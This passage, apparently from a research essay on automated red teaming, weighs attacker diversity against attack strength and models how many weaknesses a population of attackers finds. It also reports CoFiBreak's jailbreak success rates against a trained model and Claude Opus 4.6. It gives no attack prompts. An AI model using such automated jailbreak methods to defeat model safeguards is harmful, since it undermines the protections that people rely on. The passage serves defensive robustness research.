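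A developer with a fixed budget often has to accept somewhat weaker attacks to get more varied ones. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that an earlier method produced attacks that succeeded almost 100% of the time but had almost no diversity. Its own method produced more varied attacks with a fairly small drop in success. In Tava's runs, success against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points as the attacks became less varied. Comparing a varied early attacker with a narrow late one would therefore not isolate the effect of diversity, since the late attacker is also stronger.

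One reason to favor stronger attackers over more attackers is that the defender may learn nothing useful from a weak one. Mądry and colleagues' networks, for example, couldn't resist PGD after training against a one-step attack. If an attacker needs 300 GPU-days to find anything, roughly as the original Go attacker did, 1,000 GPU-days could produce three successful attackers or ten failures. Dividing compute among too many attackers may also explain why Hopper's robustness peaked at three adversaries and roughly declined as Vinitsky and colleagues increased the number to eleven, though they didn't establish the cause.

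Variety matters most when one weakness is much easier to find than the rest. If each new attacker finds the easy weakness 90% of the time, ten independent attackers will all find it 35% of the time, however strong they are. Rewarding attackers for being different, or fixing the easy weakness first as Active Attacks does, avoids repeating the same discovery. The Go attackers, which all descended from one ancestor, kept finding attacks that use rings.

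A simple model shows where returns diminish. If a defender has $m$ weaknesses and each attacker finds one of them at random, with equal chances, $k$ attackers find on average

$$m\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^k\Big]$$

different ones. With three weaknesses, three attackers find 2.1 and ten find 2.9, so most of the later attackers are wasted. With 50 weaknesses, 20 attackers find about 17 and 80 find about 40. The first case resembles Simple Push and the second laser tag. Nobody knows how many distinct weaknesses a large language model has, so the population sizes that worked in these games are a poor guide to how many attackers it needs.

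*CoFiBreak* offers a way to limit the loss of attack strength by rewarding diversity only in attacks that exceed a threshold of effectiveness. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest earlier method. Given ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 98.8% of requests against the model it had trained against and 71.0% against Claude Opus 4.6, which it had not trained against. An attacker can therefore be both strong and varied, but these figures don't measure the robustness of a defender trained on its attacks.
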